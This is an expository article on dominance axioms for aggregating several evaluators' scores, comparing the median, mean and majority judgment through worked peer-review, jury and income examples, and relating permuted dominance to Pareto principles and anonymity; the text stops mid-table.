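# Dominance axioms for combining the scores of several evaluators

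## Scores, evaluators and aggregate rankings

Many decisions require combining the scores that several people give to the same things, as when reviewers score conference papers or judges score skaters and wines. A dominance axiom requires that if one item's scores are at least as good as another's from every evaluator, the first item must not rank below the second. A stricter version requires the first item to rank higher if at least one of its scores is also better. The median, a familiar way of combining scores, violates the stricter version.

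Barceló, Duarte and colleagues (2022), in *No Agreement Without Loss*, gave a small example. Four reviewers score two papers on a scale from 0 to 10:

| | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Reviewer 3 | Reviewer 4 | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First paper | 8 | 8 | 3 | 8 | 8 | 6.75 |
| Second paper | 8 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 8.25 |

The median is the middle score when a paper's scores are put in order. Four scores have two in the middle, and for both papers these are 8 and 8. The papers therefore tie, although Reviewer 3 scores the second six points higher and the other three reviewers score the two equally. Because those three see no difference, Barceló and colleagues overstate the example when they present it as a case where most reviewers agree that one paper is largely better. It is harder to dispute that the table contains some evidence for the second paper and none for the first,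 which the median does not reflect.

*Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review* (Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia, 2018; journal version 2021), a study of conference reviewing, introduced the weak form of the axiom. Barceló and colleagues added the strict form in 2022 to criticize the method that study recommends.

### The score table and the rule

In the example, the papers are the *alternatives* and the reviewers are the *evaluators*. The *score table* holds the reviewers' scores, with one row for each alternative and one column for each evaluator. An evaluator can also be a criterion, such as novelty, or an automated scoring system.

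The scores need not be numbers. In *A theory of measuring, electing, and ranking*, Balinski and Laraki (2007) use the same kind of table for juries and elections, and they allow any ordered set of grades, including letters and phrases. At a 2006 wine competition near Bordeaux, where juries of about five tasted 1,247 wines, the judges tried out a scale of five descriptions from "Excellent" to "Mediocre". Balinski and Laraki do insist that the judges share the scale, which they call a common language. Comparing one reviewer's 8 with another's 9 makes sense only if both reviewers mean roughly the same thing by their numbers.

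An *aggregation rule* turns the whole table into one score per alternative, or into one ranking. In social choice theory, the study of how groups reach collective decisions, such a rule is standardly defined as a mapping from inputs to outputs rather than a set of instructions (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Social Choice Theory*). For example, one committee might sort each paper's scores and take the lower of the two in the middle. Another might choose the score with the smallest total distance from the reviewers' scores, taking the lowest if several tie. For the first paper in the example, a score of 8 has a total distance of 5 from the four reviews, and a score of 7 has a total distance of 7, so the second committee also arrives at 8. The two committees will agree on every other table too, so they are using the same rule, and any property of that rule holds for both.

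### Aggregate scores and rankings

A list of aggregate scores always determines a ranking, possibly with ties, but the scores cannot be recovered from the ranking. Whether a committee needs scores or only a ranking depends on the decision. A conference that accepts every paper above 7 needs scores. Using the means in the table, it would reject the first paper and accept the second. A conference with one free slot only needs to know which paper ranks higher, so a tie is a problem. Balinski and Laraki make the same distinction between wine competitions, where a full ordering is often unnecessary, and sports or elections, which must have a clear winner.

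They also show that a ranking can separate alternatives whose scores tie. Their *majority-grade* is the median grade, or the lower of the two middle grades when the number of judges is even. Their *majority-ranking* orders alternatives by majority-grade. If two alternatives tie, it removes one copy of that grade from each row and compares the medians of the remaining grades, repeating the step if they are still tied. The procedure works as follows on the reviewers' table.

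1. Both papers have a median of 8. Remove one 8 from each.
2. The first paper now has 8, 8, 3 and the second has 9, 8, 8. Both medians are 8 again. Remove another 8 from each.
3. The first paper has 8, 3 and the second has 9, 8. The lower middle grades are 3 and 8, so the second paper ranks ahead.

Balinski and Laraki prove that this procedure leaves two alternatives tied only when they have received exactly the same set of grades. So scoring by the median and ranking by repeated medians give different results in the example, although both are based on the median.

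Balinski and Laraki put the extra information back into a single number by writing the successive medians one after another as decimals, which gives the first paper 8.080308 and the second 8.080809. They then rescale so that a paper with four 8s gets exactly 8, which gives about 7.9995 and 8.000001. These numbers order the papers correctly, but the size of the gap should not be interpreted, since a disagreement of six points has become a difference of 0.0005.

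Information can also be lost in the inputs. Much of social choice theory starts from each person's ranking rather than their scores. A ranking from Reviewer 3 would show that they preferred the second paper, but not that they gave one paper a 3 and the other a 9.

### Axioms

In this field, an axiom is a condition that the aggregation rule must meet for every possible score table. The economist Kenneth Arrow brought the axiomatic method into the study of collective decisions in 1951. He considered all the rules of a certain kind, rather than one voting system at a time, and asked which of them meet a short list of conditions.

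A filter like this is necessary because there are so many possible rules. With just two papers, four reviewers and whole-number scores from 0 to 10, there are 11⁸ = 214,358,881 possible score tables. A rule gives each table one of three verdicts (first paper ahead, second paper ahead, or tie), and every combination of verdicts is a different rule. Nearly all of these rules are absurd, and an axiom states precisely what is absurd about some of them.

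A rule must satisfy an axiom for every possible table of scores, so one table is enough to show that the rule violates it. The example therefore proves that the median violates the strict axiom. The mean separates the two papers in the example, but proving that it satisfies the axiom requires an argument that covers every table. Noothigattu and colleagues also require their axioms to hold for any number of reviewers and any number of papers.

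Noothigattu and colleagues defend judging a rule by tables that will never occur. They say that social choice theory deliberately looks for imaginary cases in which the right result is clear. Voters almost never agree unanimously that one candidate is better than another, but if they did, electing the worse one would be indefensible, so a rule that could do so is flawed.

*Consensus*, the simplest axiom in this literature, requires that if all evaluators give an alternative the same score, its aggregate score is that score. For example, a paper with four 8s must get 8. The mean, median, maximum and minimum all satisfy this axiom. The sum violates it because it gives the paper 32, even though it ranks fully reviewed papers exactly as the mean does. Consensus therefore doesn't apply to rules that output only a ranking. It also doesn't constrain the aggregate scores in the example, because neither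 paper there has four equal scores.

A rule is *strategyproof* if no evaluator can bring the aggregate scores closer to their own true scores by misreporting. Noothigattu and colleagues measure closeness by the square root of the sum, over all papers, of the squared differences between the aggregate score and the evaluator's true score. Other standard measures of distance lead to the same results.

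The mean fails this test. Reviewer 3 thinks the first paper deserves a 3, and its mean is 6.75. Reporting 0 instead lowers the mean to 6, which is closer to 3. The same false report doesn't change the median, because the middle two scores are still 8 and 8. A reviewer whose true score is below the median can only raise the median by misreporting, and a reviewer whose true score is above it can only lower it, so any change moves the median further from what the reviewer believes.

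This protection can fail when a judge cares about who wins rather than whether the scores are right. Suppose that three judges give skater A the scores 4, 5 and 8, and skater B the scores 4, 6 and 7. The medians are 5 and 6, so B is ahead. The third judge prefers A and reports 0 for B instead of 7. B's median falls to 4, and A wins. The lie has moved B's aggregate away from the judge's true score of 7, so it does not count against strategyproofness as defined above, but it has changed the ranking as the judge wanted. Balinski and Laraki prove that no continuous grading method meeting their basic conditions, which include consensus, can rule out this manipulation of rankings, even if its scores are strategyproof.

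Noothigattu and colleagues considered weak dominance together with consensus and strategyproofness, and found that the median is the only rule in the family they studied that satisfies all three axioms. This is a serious argument for the median, even though it ties 8, 8, 3, 8 with 8, 8, 9, 8.

### Pareto efficiency and the Pareto principle

Dominance between alternatives resembles an older idea from economics, named after Vilfredo Pareto (1848–1923). Two versions of Pareto's idea are in use, and they apply to different things.

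A chosen alternative is *Pareto efficient* if no other available alternative is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. If a conference has one slot and gives it to the first paper, the choice is inefficient because three reviewers consider the second paper just as good and the fourth considers it better. Often several alternatives are efficient. If a third paper scores 9, 7, 7 and 7, Reviewer 1 puts it above the second paper and the other three put it below. Either paper would then be an efficient choice, so the committee can't use efficiency to decide between them.

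The *Pareto principle*, in the weak form that Arrow used, requires the group's ranking to place *a* above *b* whenever every individual strictly prefers *a* to *b*.

Plurality voting, which ranks candidates by their number of first places, can choose an efficient winner and still violate the weak Pareto principle further down the ranking, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Suppose that every voter ranks *x* first, *y* second and *z* third. Then *x* wins and is an efficient choice, but *y* and *z* tie with no first places, although every voter prefers *y* to *z*.

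The weak Pareto principle does not apply to the reviewers' example, because only one of the four strictly prefers the second paper. Dominance axioms are meant to cover such cases. Noothigattu and colleagues call their axiom "efficiency" and describe it as similar to Pareto efficiency. This can be confusing, because the axiom is a condition on the aggregate scores of any two papers, and in that respect it is closer to the Pareto principle than to a property of the winner.

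Pareto's idea is also about what is good *for* people, which a score need not measure. Balinski and Laraki point out that a judge may dislike a wine and still grade it highly on its merits. To apply the idea to scores, we have to replace "better for someone" with "scored higher by someone".

### The meanings of "consistency"

Barceló and colleagues call their strict axiom "consistency". The word was already taken, at least twice.

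In voting theory, consistency usually means that if two separate bodies of evidence lead to the same verdict, combining them does too. Two recent papers use the word this way for social ranking, the problem of ranking individuals by the results of the teams they belong to. Suzuki, Aleandri and Moretti (2026), in *Consistencies in Social Ranking*, give the example of a technical director who has one ranking of line-ups from a national league and another, of different line-ups, from an international competition. If one player places at least as high as another based on each ranking, that player must also do so when the rankings are combined, and must place strictly higher if either ranking alone gave that result. Suzuki, Moretti and Ruellé (2026), in *Consistency, unanimity, and the Borda rule in social ranking*, describe the axiom as agreement between the judgments of two sub-societies and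 that of the unified society. Both papers trace it to H. P. Young's 1974 work on the Borda rule, which gives candidates points for their position on each ballot.

This is a different requirement from strict dominance, and a rule can meet either one without the other. A rule that declares every pair of papers tied is consistent in the voting sense, trivially, and it fails strict dominance as badly as a rule can. The majority-ranking is the reverse case. It always puts a paper ahead of one that it strictly dominates, but take two groups of three reviewers:

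| | Scores for *a* | Scores for *b* | Medians | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 0, 5, 5 | 4, 4, 10 | 5 and 4 | *a* |
| Second group | 0, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 10 | 2 and 1 | *a* |
| Both groups | 0, 0, 2, 2, 5, 5 | 1, 1, 4, 4, 10, 10 | 2 and 4 | *b* |

Each group separately prefers *a*, and together they prefer *b*.

In statistics, an estimator is consistent if it converges to the true value as the data grow. Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, is a result of this kind: if jurors judge independently and each is more likely than not to be right, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the jury grows. Consistency in this sense requires a true answer. Noothigattu and colleagues turned to axioms because peer review has no ground truth against which to check a rule.

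## Testing whether one alternative dominates another

In the table with four reviewers, nobody scored the first paper above the second. Reviewers usually disagree more than that. Barceló and colleagues also give an example with three reviewers:

| | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Reviewer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First paper | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Second paper | 2 | 3 | 9 |

Reviewer 1 prefers the first paper and the other two prefer the second. Whether the second paper dominates depends on whether we may compare one reviewer's score with another's.

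### Same-evaluator and permuted dominance

Evaluator *i* gives alternative *a* the score *aᵢ*. Alternative *a* has *same-evaluator dominance* over *b* if *aᵢ* ≥ *bᵢ* for every evaluator *i*. Neither paper in the example has same-evaluator dominance over the other, because each received a higher score than the other from at least one reviewer.

*Permuted dominance* lets the scores change hands. It requires only a permutation σ of the evaluators, meaning a one-to-one matching of the evaluators with each other, such that *aᵢ* ≥ *b*_σ(*i*) for every *i*. In the example, match the scores as follows:

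- the second paper's 2 (from Reviewer 1) with the first paper's 1 (from Reviewer 2)
- the second paper's 3 (from Reviewer 2) with the first paper's 3 (from Reviewer 1)
- the second paper's 9 with the first paper's 4 (both from Reviewer 3)

The second paper's score is at least as high in every pair, so it permuted-dominates the first.

Dominance of either kind is *strict* if at least one of the inequalities is strict, as two of them are here. Same-evaluator dominance implies permuted dominance, since we can match every evaluator with themselves, but the example shows that the converse is false.

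Barceló and colleagues say there is a "clear preference" for one paper here, which the median doesn't reflect because it is 3 for both papers. The preference is clear only if it doesn't matter who gave which score, because Reviewer 1 would disagree with it.

### Three tests for permuted dominance

Ten evaluators can be matched in 10! = 3,628,800 ways, so trying every matching is a poor method. Fortunately, these three tests always give the same answer:

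- **Matching.** Some one-to-one matching pairs every score of *b* with a score of *a* that is at least as high.
- **Sorting.** With both lists in order from highest to lowest, every score of *a* is at least as high as the score of *b* in the same place.
- **Thresholds.** For every number *t*, at least as many of *a*'s scores as of *b*'s are *t* or higher.

Noothigattu and colleagues define dominance by matching and mention that sorting is equivalent. To prove that all three tests are equivalent, it is enough to show that the first implies the second, the second implies the third, and the third implies the first.

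1. *Sorting implies matching.* Pair the highest score of *a* with the highest of *b*, the second highest with the second highest, and so on.
2. *Matching implies thresholds.* Every score of *b* that reaches *t* has a partner in *a* that also reaches *t*. No two scores share a partner, so *a* has at least as many scores that reach *t*.
3. *Thresholds imply sorting.* Let *t* be the *k*th highest score of *b*. At least *k* of *b*'s scores reach *t*, so at least *k* of *a*'s do as well, and the *k*th highest score of *a* must be *t* or more.

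For the three reviewers, sorting gives 9, 3, 2 for the second paper and 4, 3, 1 for the first. The threshold counts are:

| Scores of at least | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First paper | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Second paper | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The last step of the proof uses only thresholds that are scores of *b*, so checking the thresholds 1, 3 and 4 would have been enough to confirm that the second paper dominates. The dominance is strict exactly when the two sorted lists differ somewhere.

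The threshold test also works when the alternatives have different numbers of evaluators, if we compare shares instead of counts. Suppose one paper has the scores 9, 8, 7, 6 and another has 8, 7, 5. Three quarters of the first paper's scores are at least 7, compared with two thirds of the second's. At a threshold of 8 the shares are a half and a third, and the second paper does not have the larger share at any threshold. This relation is called *first-order stochastic dominance* in the theory of choice under risk, where the shares are probabilities, as if we drew one of each paper's reviews at random.

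Shares don't reflect the number of reviews. A paper with a single review of 9 strictly dominates a paper with nine 9s and one 8, although most editors would trust the ten reviews more.

### Pairs that dominance leaves unranked

If *a* strictly dominates *b*, in either sense, then *a*'s scores have a larger sum, because each is at least as high as the score of *b* it is matched with, and at least one is higher. So *a* and *b* can't strictly dominate each other.

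This argument needs a finite number of evaluators. With infinitely many, a list of scores can strictly dominate a rearrangement of itself, as *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (2024) explains. For example, there might be one evaluator for each integer, with those from 0 upwards giving a score of 1 and the rest giving 0. Moving every score up one place makes the 1s begin at evaluator 1. The original list then has a higher score than the rearranged one from evaluator 0 and the same score from everyone else.

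Dominance is also transitive. If *a* dominates *b* and *b* dominates *c*, then *a* dominates *c*. This follows from comparing the three sorted lists place by place, or the three scores from each evaluator. If either of the first two relations is strict, *a* strictly dominates *c*, so strict dominance never produces a cycle.

Dominance doesn't rank every pair of alternatives. If one has scores of 5 and 5 and the other has 9 and 1, neither dominates, because the second has the higher maximum and the first has the higher minimum. Raising the 9 to 10 would give the second the larger sum, but still neither would dominate. Comparing sums, maximums and minimums is a quick way to rule dominance out, because a dominant alternative can't be lower on any of them.

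The share of pairs that go unranked depends heavily on the number of evaluators. As a baseline, suppose all the scores are independent random draws from the same continuous distribution, so there are no ties and neither paper is really better. The chance that all *n* evaluators prefer the same paper is then 2 × (1/2)ⁿ. Under permuted dominance, the chance that one paper dominates the other is 2/(*n* + 1). For example, when four evaluators' scores for both papers are ranked together from highest to lowest, the two papers' scores can fall in 70 equally likely orders. In 14 of these, the first paper has at least as many scores as the second at every point counting from the top. In another 14 the second paper has at least as many as the first, so the chance of dominance is 28/70, or 2/5.

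| Evaluators | Chance of same-evaluator dominance | Chance of permuted dominance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 4 | 12.5% | 40% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 18% |

Papers that differ in quality should dominate each other more often than this. Permuted dominance still ranks more pairs than same-evaluator dominance, and the ratio grows with the size of the panel. Permuted dominance is about 1.3 times as likely to rank a pair with two evaluators and about 93 times as likely with ten.

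### From Suppes to rank dominance

Philosophers and economists studied permuted dominance long before anyone applied it to peer review. In *Some Formal Models of Grading Principles*, Suppes (1966) wanted to define when one outcome for two people is more just than another. He required any "grading principle" to be asymmetric and transitive, but not to rank every pair. One such principle is unanimity, which ranks one distribution of goods above another if nobody gets less and somebody gets more. This is strict same-evaluator dominance, with people's shares in place of evaluators' scores. Suppes thought it so weak a requirement that an administrator who violated it would be driven out of office.

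Suppes's relation "more just than" also allows the two people to be swapped when comparing outcomes. One outcome is more just than another if each person does at least as well in it as the same person does in the other outcome, or if each does at least as well as the *other* person does there. In either case, at least one of them must do strictly better. Because the outcomes are only ranked and have no numbers to add up, Suppes proves asymmetry by going through the possible cases.

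Suppes acknowledged that the relation settles little. In the prisoner's dilemma, two suspects must each decide whether to confess. If neither does, both receive a minor conviction, which is more just than the heavier sentences they receive if both confess. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other gets the maximum sentence. The relation doesn't rank this outcome against either of the others. Suppes also describes a game in which one outcome gives one player the best result and the other the worst, while a second outcome gives both something in between. The second outcome seemed fairer to Suppes, but the relation doesn't rank the two, just as it doesn't rank 5, 5 against 9, 1.

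The economist Amartya Sen took up the principle in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), and it became known as the Suppes–Sen grading principle. His *Welfare Inequalities and Rawlsian Axiomatics* (1976) states it as an axiom for two people, with a weak part and a strict part. If some matching puts each position in *x* at least as high as its partner in *y*, society must consider *x* at least as good as *y*. If at least one of those comparisons is strict, society must consider *x* better. Barceló and colleagues' strict axiom has the same two parts.

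Rubin Saposnik, also an economist, reached the same relation by comparing incomes in *Rank-dominance in income distributions* (1981). He starts from John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose between societies without knowing what position they will have. Rawls concentrated on the lowest position, but Saposnik supposes that people think themselves equally likely to occupy any of them. One income distribution *rank-dominates* another if the income in every position, from poorest to richest, is at least as great, which is the sorting test. In Saposnik's example, two people have incomes of 5 and 3 in one distribution and 2 and 4 in the other. The first distribution rank-dominates the second because its sorted incomes, 3 and 5, are higher than 2 and 4 in both positions, even though the second person has a lower income in it.

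Saposnik proves that three statements are equivalent. In terms of scores, they are:

1. *a* permuted-dominates *b*.
2. Every rule that ignores who gave which score, and never lowers an aggregate because a score rose, gives *a* at least as high an aggregate as *b*.
3. For every increasing function *u*, the average of *u*(score) is at least as high for *a* as for *b*.

It is not hard to see why. If *a* permuted-dominates *b*, sort both lists, which makes no difference to a rule that ignores who gave which score. Then raise *b*'s scores place by place until they equal *a*'s, which can't lower the aggregate. So statement 1 implies statement 2, and statement 3 follows because averages of *u* are rules of this kind. Now suppose that *a* does not permuted-dominate *b*. At some threshold *t*, fewer of *a*'s scores than of *b*'s reach *t*. Let *u* be 1 for scores of *t* or more and 0 for lower scores,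 and *b* has the higher average. (If *u* has to be strictly increasing, add a very small amount for each extra point.)

So permuted dominance covers exactly the comparisons on which all these rules agree. The lists (5, 5) and (9, 1) have the same mean. If we average the square roots of the scores, (5, 5) is ahead by about 2.24 to 2, but if we average their squares, (9, 1) is ahead by 41 to 25. Dominance doesn't rank this pair, so someone who wants to rank it has to decide how much a very high score should make up for a very low one.

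Saposnik's 1981 article shows that rank dominance implies the Suppes–Sen principle. Saposnik (1983), in *On evaluating income distributions*, gives the full equivalence.

### Comparing one evaluator's scale with another's

Saposnik could swap people's incomes because a dollar is the same amount of money whoever receives it, but scores have no such unit. Permuted dominance compares a 3 from Reviewer 1 with a 3 from Reviewer 2, so it depends on the common language that Balinski and Laraki require judges to share, in which a score means the same thing whoever gives it.

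A change in one reviewer's scale can even reverse the result. Suppose that Reviewer 1 has the same opinions as before but uses the ends of the scale, giving a 10 where they gave a 3 and a 0 where they gave a 2:

| | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Reviewer 3 | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First paper | 10 | 1 | 4 | 10, 4, 1 |
| Second paper | 0 | 3 | 9 | 9, 3, 0 |

Now the first paper strictly permuted-dominates the second. No reviewer has changed their mind about which paper is better.

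Same-evaluator dominance survives any increasing change of one evaluator's scale, because an evaluator who scored *a* at least as high as *b* still does after the change. Permuted dominance survives every such change only when same-evaluator dominance also holds. If some evaluator prefers *b*, we can stretch their scale until their score for *b* is the highest in either list, and then no rearrangement of the scores lets *a* dominate. *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles* (2025) argues for a parallel point in welfare economics, that the usual anonymity axiom, which treats a list and its rearrangements as equally good, is too strong if we can't compare one person's well-being with another's.

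In *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, Wang and Shah (2018) assume that each item has a true value, which each reviewer converts into a score using their own unknown, strictly increasing function. One reviewer might give only scores between 0.6 and 1, and another only scores between 0 and 0.4. Or one reviewer's 0.2 and 0.3 might correspond to another's 0.1 and 0.9, which no correction for average leniency would fix. Standardising each reviewer's scores is a common remedy, but Wang and Shah quote John Langford, a program chair of the machine-learning conference ICML in 2012, who found that normalization generally made things worse.

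Wang and Shah prove that reviewers' scores can contain useful information beyond their rankings, although many researchers have concluded that only the rankings are worth keeping. Suppose a lenient reviewer would give the better of two papers 0.9 and the worse one 0.7, while a strict reviewer would give them 0.3 and 0.1. Each reviewer receives one paper at random. The lenient reviewer's paper always has the higher score, so choosing the higher score is right only half the time. But the gap between the scores is 0.8 when the lenient reviewer has the better paper and 0.4 when they have the worse one. Wang and Shah's method therefore chooses the higher-scored paper with a probability that rises with the gap. With one formula they suggest, it is right 72% of the time in the first case and 36% in the second, or 54% overall.

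The method does better than a coin flip whatever the reviewers' scales are, and Wang and Shah prove that no deterministic method can guarantee this. With one review per paper, permuted dominance means having the higher score, so it can't guarantee this either. A slightly better chance of being right is also much less than an axiom needs, since an axiom has to determine which paper must rank higher in every case.

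Letter grades cause problems even for same-evaluator dominance. In *Grading in Groups*, the philosopher Morreau imagines two job candidates, Jack and Jill, who take two tests. Mr. Easy marks one test and requires only 60% for a B, while Ms. Measly marks the other and requires 85%.

| | Jack | Jill |
|---|---|---|
| Mr. Easy | 63%, B | 89%, B |
| Ms. Measly | 88%, B | 64%, D |

Jack's grades dominate Jill's grader by grader, but each candidate has the higher percentage on one test. Jill's percentages permuted-dominate Jack's, because hers are 89 and 64 and his are 88 and 63. Turning percentages into grades merges different scores, so this doesn't contradict the result about increasing changes of scale. If Jack had been at least as good on both percentages, his grades would have been at least as good too, but having grades at least as good doesn't guarantee the same for percentages. Morreau's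 conclusion that the graders might consider Jill better also depends on a common scale, since it treats a percentage from Mr. Easy as equivalent to one from Ms. Measly.

Written definitions of the grades help, but Morreau doubts that they can fix the thresholds, because expressions such as "very good" also mean different things to different people. A rule is sound if, whenever it ranks one item above another based on the grades, the graders' underlying opinions support that ranking. A rule can be sound if all the graders are known to use the same thresholds. Morreau proves that if nothing is known about the thresholds, no sound rule can also satisfy conditions adapted from Arrow's theorem.

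## Writing dominance as an axiom, and its relation to Pareto efficiency

If the evaluators do share a scale, it is reasonable to want the aggregate scores to follow dominance, but there are several ways to require this. The two dominance axioms use permuted dominance. The two Pareto axioms, which are older, compare each evaluator's scores only with that evaluator's other scores.

| Axiom | Condition on the scores | Requirement on the aggregate |
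|---|---|---|
| Weak dominance | *a* permuted-dominates *b* | *a* at least as high as *b* |
| Strict dominance | *a* permuted-dominates *b* | *a* at least as high as *b*, and strictly higher if the dominance is strict |
| Weak Pareto | Every evaluator scores *a* above *b* | *a* strictly above *b* |
| Strong Pareto | No evaluator scores *b* above *a*, and at least one scores *a* above *b* | *a* strictly above *b* |

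Weak dominance is the axiom that Noothigattu and colleagues call "efficiency", and strict dominance is the one that Barceló and colleagues call "consistency".

Economists often add a clause to strong Pareto. D'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, require *a* to be at least as good as *b* whenever everyone considers it at least as good. Under this clause, two alternatives with the same score from every evaluator must tie. The version in the table doesn't require such ties.

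### Which axioms imply which

Three implications follow almost directly from the definitions.

- *Strict dominance implies weak dominance*, because it includes it.
- *Strict dominance implies strong Pareto.* If nobody scores *b* above *a* and somebody scores *a* above *b*, then *a* has strict same-evaluator dominance, which is a special case of strict permuted dominance.
- *Strong Pareto implies weak Pareto.* If everyone scores *a* above *b*, then nobody scores *b* above *a* and at least one evaluator scores *a* above *b*.

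So strict dominance implies the other three axioms. Apart from these, no axiom in the table implies another, as the following rules show:

| Rule | Weak dominance | Strict dominance | Weak Pareto | Strong Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give every alternative a 5 | yes | no | no | no |
| Take the median | yes | no | yes | no |
| Copy Evaluator 1's scores | no | no | yes | no |
| Take the mean, counting Evaluator 1 twice | no | no | yes | yes |
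| Take the mean | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The first rule never ranks one alternative above another, so it never ranks a dominated alternative above the one that dominates it. The median satisfies weak Pareto because, if everyone prefers *a*, the sorted scores of *a* are higher in every place, including the middle. It violates strong Pareto in the example with four reviewers, where only Reviewer 3 distinguishes the papers.

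One pair of alternatives shows that the third and fourth rules violate weak dominance. Let *a* have scores of 2 and 5 from Evaluators 1 and 2, and let *b* have 4 and 2. Then *a* strictly permuted-dominates *b*, since its sorted scores are 5 and 2, while those of *b* are 4 and 2. But *b* wins 4 to 2 if only Evaluator 1 counts, and 10/3 to 3 if Evaluator 1 counts twice.

The Pareto axioms therefore allow a committee to give a senior reviewer more weight, which weak dominance forbids. But weak dominance allows a committee to ignore the reviews.

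### "Efficiency" without efficient choices

The rule that gives every paper a 5 satisfies the axiom named "efficiency", but it can lead to inefficient choices. All the papers tie for first place, so a committee that picks a top-ranked paper might pick one that every reviewer considers the worst.

Consensus rules this out, since a paper with four 8s must get 8. It doesn't solve the problem, though. Suppose there are two evaluators, and the aggregate is the median of their scores and a fixed 2.5:

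| | Evaluator 1 | Evaluator 2 | Fixed number | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First alternative | 2 | 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Second alternative | 1 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Both evaluators prefer the first alternative, but the rule ties the two alternatives. The rule satisfies consensus, because the median of *x*, *x* and 2.5 is *x*. It also satisfies weak dominance, because it ignores who gave which score and never lowers an aggregate when a score rises. It is strategyproof for the same reason as the ordinary median. For *n* evaluators, adding *n* − 1 copies of 2.5 has the same effect, because the aggregate is then 2.5 whenever some scores are above 2.5 and others are below.

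In the example, a committee could break the tie in favor of the second alternative, which both evaluators consider worse.

If there are finitely many alternatives, weak dominance guarantees that at least one top-ranked alternative is efficient. If a top-ranked alternative is inefficient, another is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. Its aggregate is at least as high, so it is top-ranked too. If it is also inefficient, the same argument leads to a third alternative, and so on. Strict dominance has no cycles, so this process must end, and it can only end at an efficient alternative. An inefficient alternative can therefore be top-ranked only if it ties with an efficient one, and a committee could avoid choosing it by checking the tied papers for dominance.

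Under the strict-dominance axiom, every top-ranked alternative is Pareto efficient. If some *b* were at least as good as *a* for everyone and better for someone, *b* would have a higher aggregate, and *a* would not be top-ranked. This argument needs only strong Pareto. Weak Pareto guarantees only that no other alternative is better than the chosen one for *everyone*.

"Efficiency" can also refer to the whole set of aggregate scores, if evaluators care about all of them together. Elkind, Greger and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Score*, study the division of a budget, where each person proposes percentages for several projects and wants the result to be as close as possible to their own proposal. They measure distance by adding up the differences over all the projects. Taking the mean of the proposals always gives a project more if someone raises its proposed share. Nevertheless, the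 result can be inefficient, as in this example:

| | Project 1 | Project 2 | Project 3 | Distance from the mean | Distance from 0, 30, 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 30 | 30 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Person 2 | 0 | 30 | 70 | 20 | 0 |
| Person 3 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Mean | 10 | 20 | 70 | | |

Replacing the mean's result with 0, 30, 70 helps Person 2 and hurts nobody. The mean can still satisfy the dominance axioms, because they compare two alternatives within one result, while Elkind and colleagues compare whole results.

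### From strong Pareto to strict dominance

Strong Pareto covers only same-evaluator dominance. To extend it to permuted dominance, we need a condition on how a rule treats an alternative when that alternative's scores are reshuffled among the evaluators. A rule has *row anonymity* if two alternatives tie whenever they have the same scores in a different order.

Row anonymity, strong Pareto and transitivity together imply the strict-dominance axiom. To prove this, suppose that *a* permuted-dominates *b*.

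1. Reshuffle *a*'s scores so that each comes from the same evaluator as the score of *b* that it matches. Call the result *a′*. By row anonymity, *a′* ties with *a*.
2. Now *a′* has same-evaluator dominance over *b*. If it is strict, strong Pareto puts *a′* above *b*. Since *a* ties with *a′*, transitivity puts *a* above *b*.
3. If it is not strict, *a′* and *b* have exactly the same scores. Then *a* is a reshuffled version of *b*, and they tie by row anonymity.

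In the example with three reviewers, swapping the second paper's first two scores turns 2, 3, 9 into 3, 2, 9, which is at least as high as the first paper's 3, 1, 4 from every reviewer. A paper with the scores 3, 2, 9 may not exist, so the proof assumes that the rule ranks lists of scores whether or not any paper has received them.

The converse also holds for such rules. Strict dominance implies strong Pareto, as shown above. It also implies row anonymity, because two lists that contain the same scores in different orders permuted-dominate each other, so neither can have the higher aggregate.

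The proof fails without transitivity. Sen's *Pareto extension rule* puts *a* above *b* if *a* has strict same-evaluator dominance over *b*, and ties them if neither dominates the other. Suzuki (2026), in *Aggregating Rankings of Coalitions to Rank Individuals*, describes it as a classical way to avoid Arrow's impossibility theorem by weakening the demands on social rationality. The rule satisfies strong Pareto, and it satisfies row anonymity because a finite list can't strictly dominate a rearrangement of itself. But it puts 3, 2, 9 above 3, 1, 4 and ties 2, 3, 9 with both. The tie between 2, 3, 9 and 3, 1, 4 violates strict dominance.

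### Two kinds of anonymity

The usual anonymity axiom, which we can call *table anonymity*, is weaker than row anonymity. It requires the ranking to stay the same if evaluators exchange their scores for *all* the alternatives at once, which reorders the columns of the table. *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* uses "Anonymity" for the row condition and "Permutation Invariance" for the table condition.

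Balinski and Laraki (2017), in *Majority Judgment vs. Majority Rule*, give grades from a real jury that show the difference. In 2015, six jurors at Université Paris-Dauphine graded six students who were applying for doctoral fellowships. Two of the students received these grades:

| | Juror 1 | Juror 2 | Juror 3 | Jurors 4, 5 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student D | Very Good | Good | Passable | Good |
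| Student E | Good | Passable | Very Good | Good |

Both students have one Very Good, four Goods and one Passable, so row anonymity requires a tie. Jurors 1 and 2 prefer D by one grade each, and Juror 3 prefers E by two, so a majority vote would put D ahead. Majority voting satisfies table anonymity, because it doesn't matter *which* two jurors prefer D. Whether a tie is the right result depends on whether a Very Good from Juror 3 is worth the same as one from Juror 1, a question that doesn't arise under table anonymity.

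Even with strong Pareto and a transitive ranking, table anonymity isn't enough for the dominance axioms. Consider a rule that rescales each evaluator's scores so that their lowest is 0 and their highest is 1, and then adds them up:

| | Evaluator 1 | Evaluator 2 | Evaluator 3 | Rescaled | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
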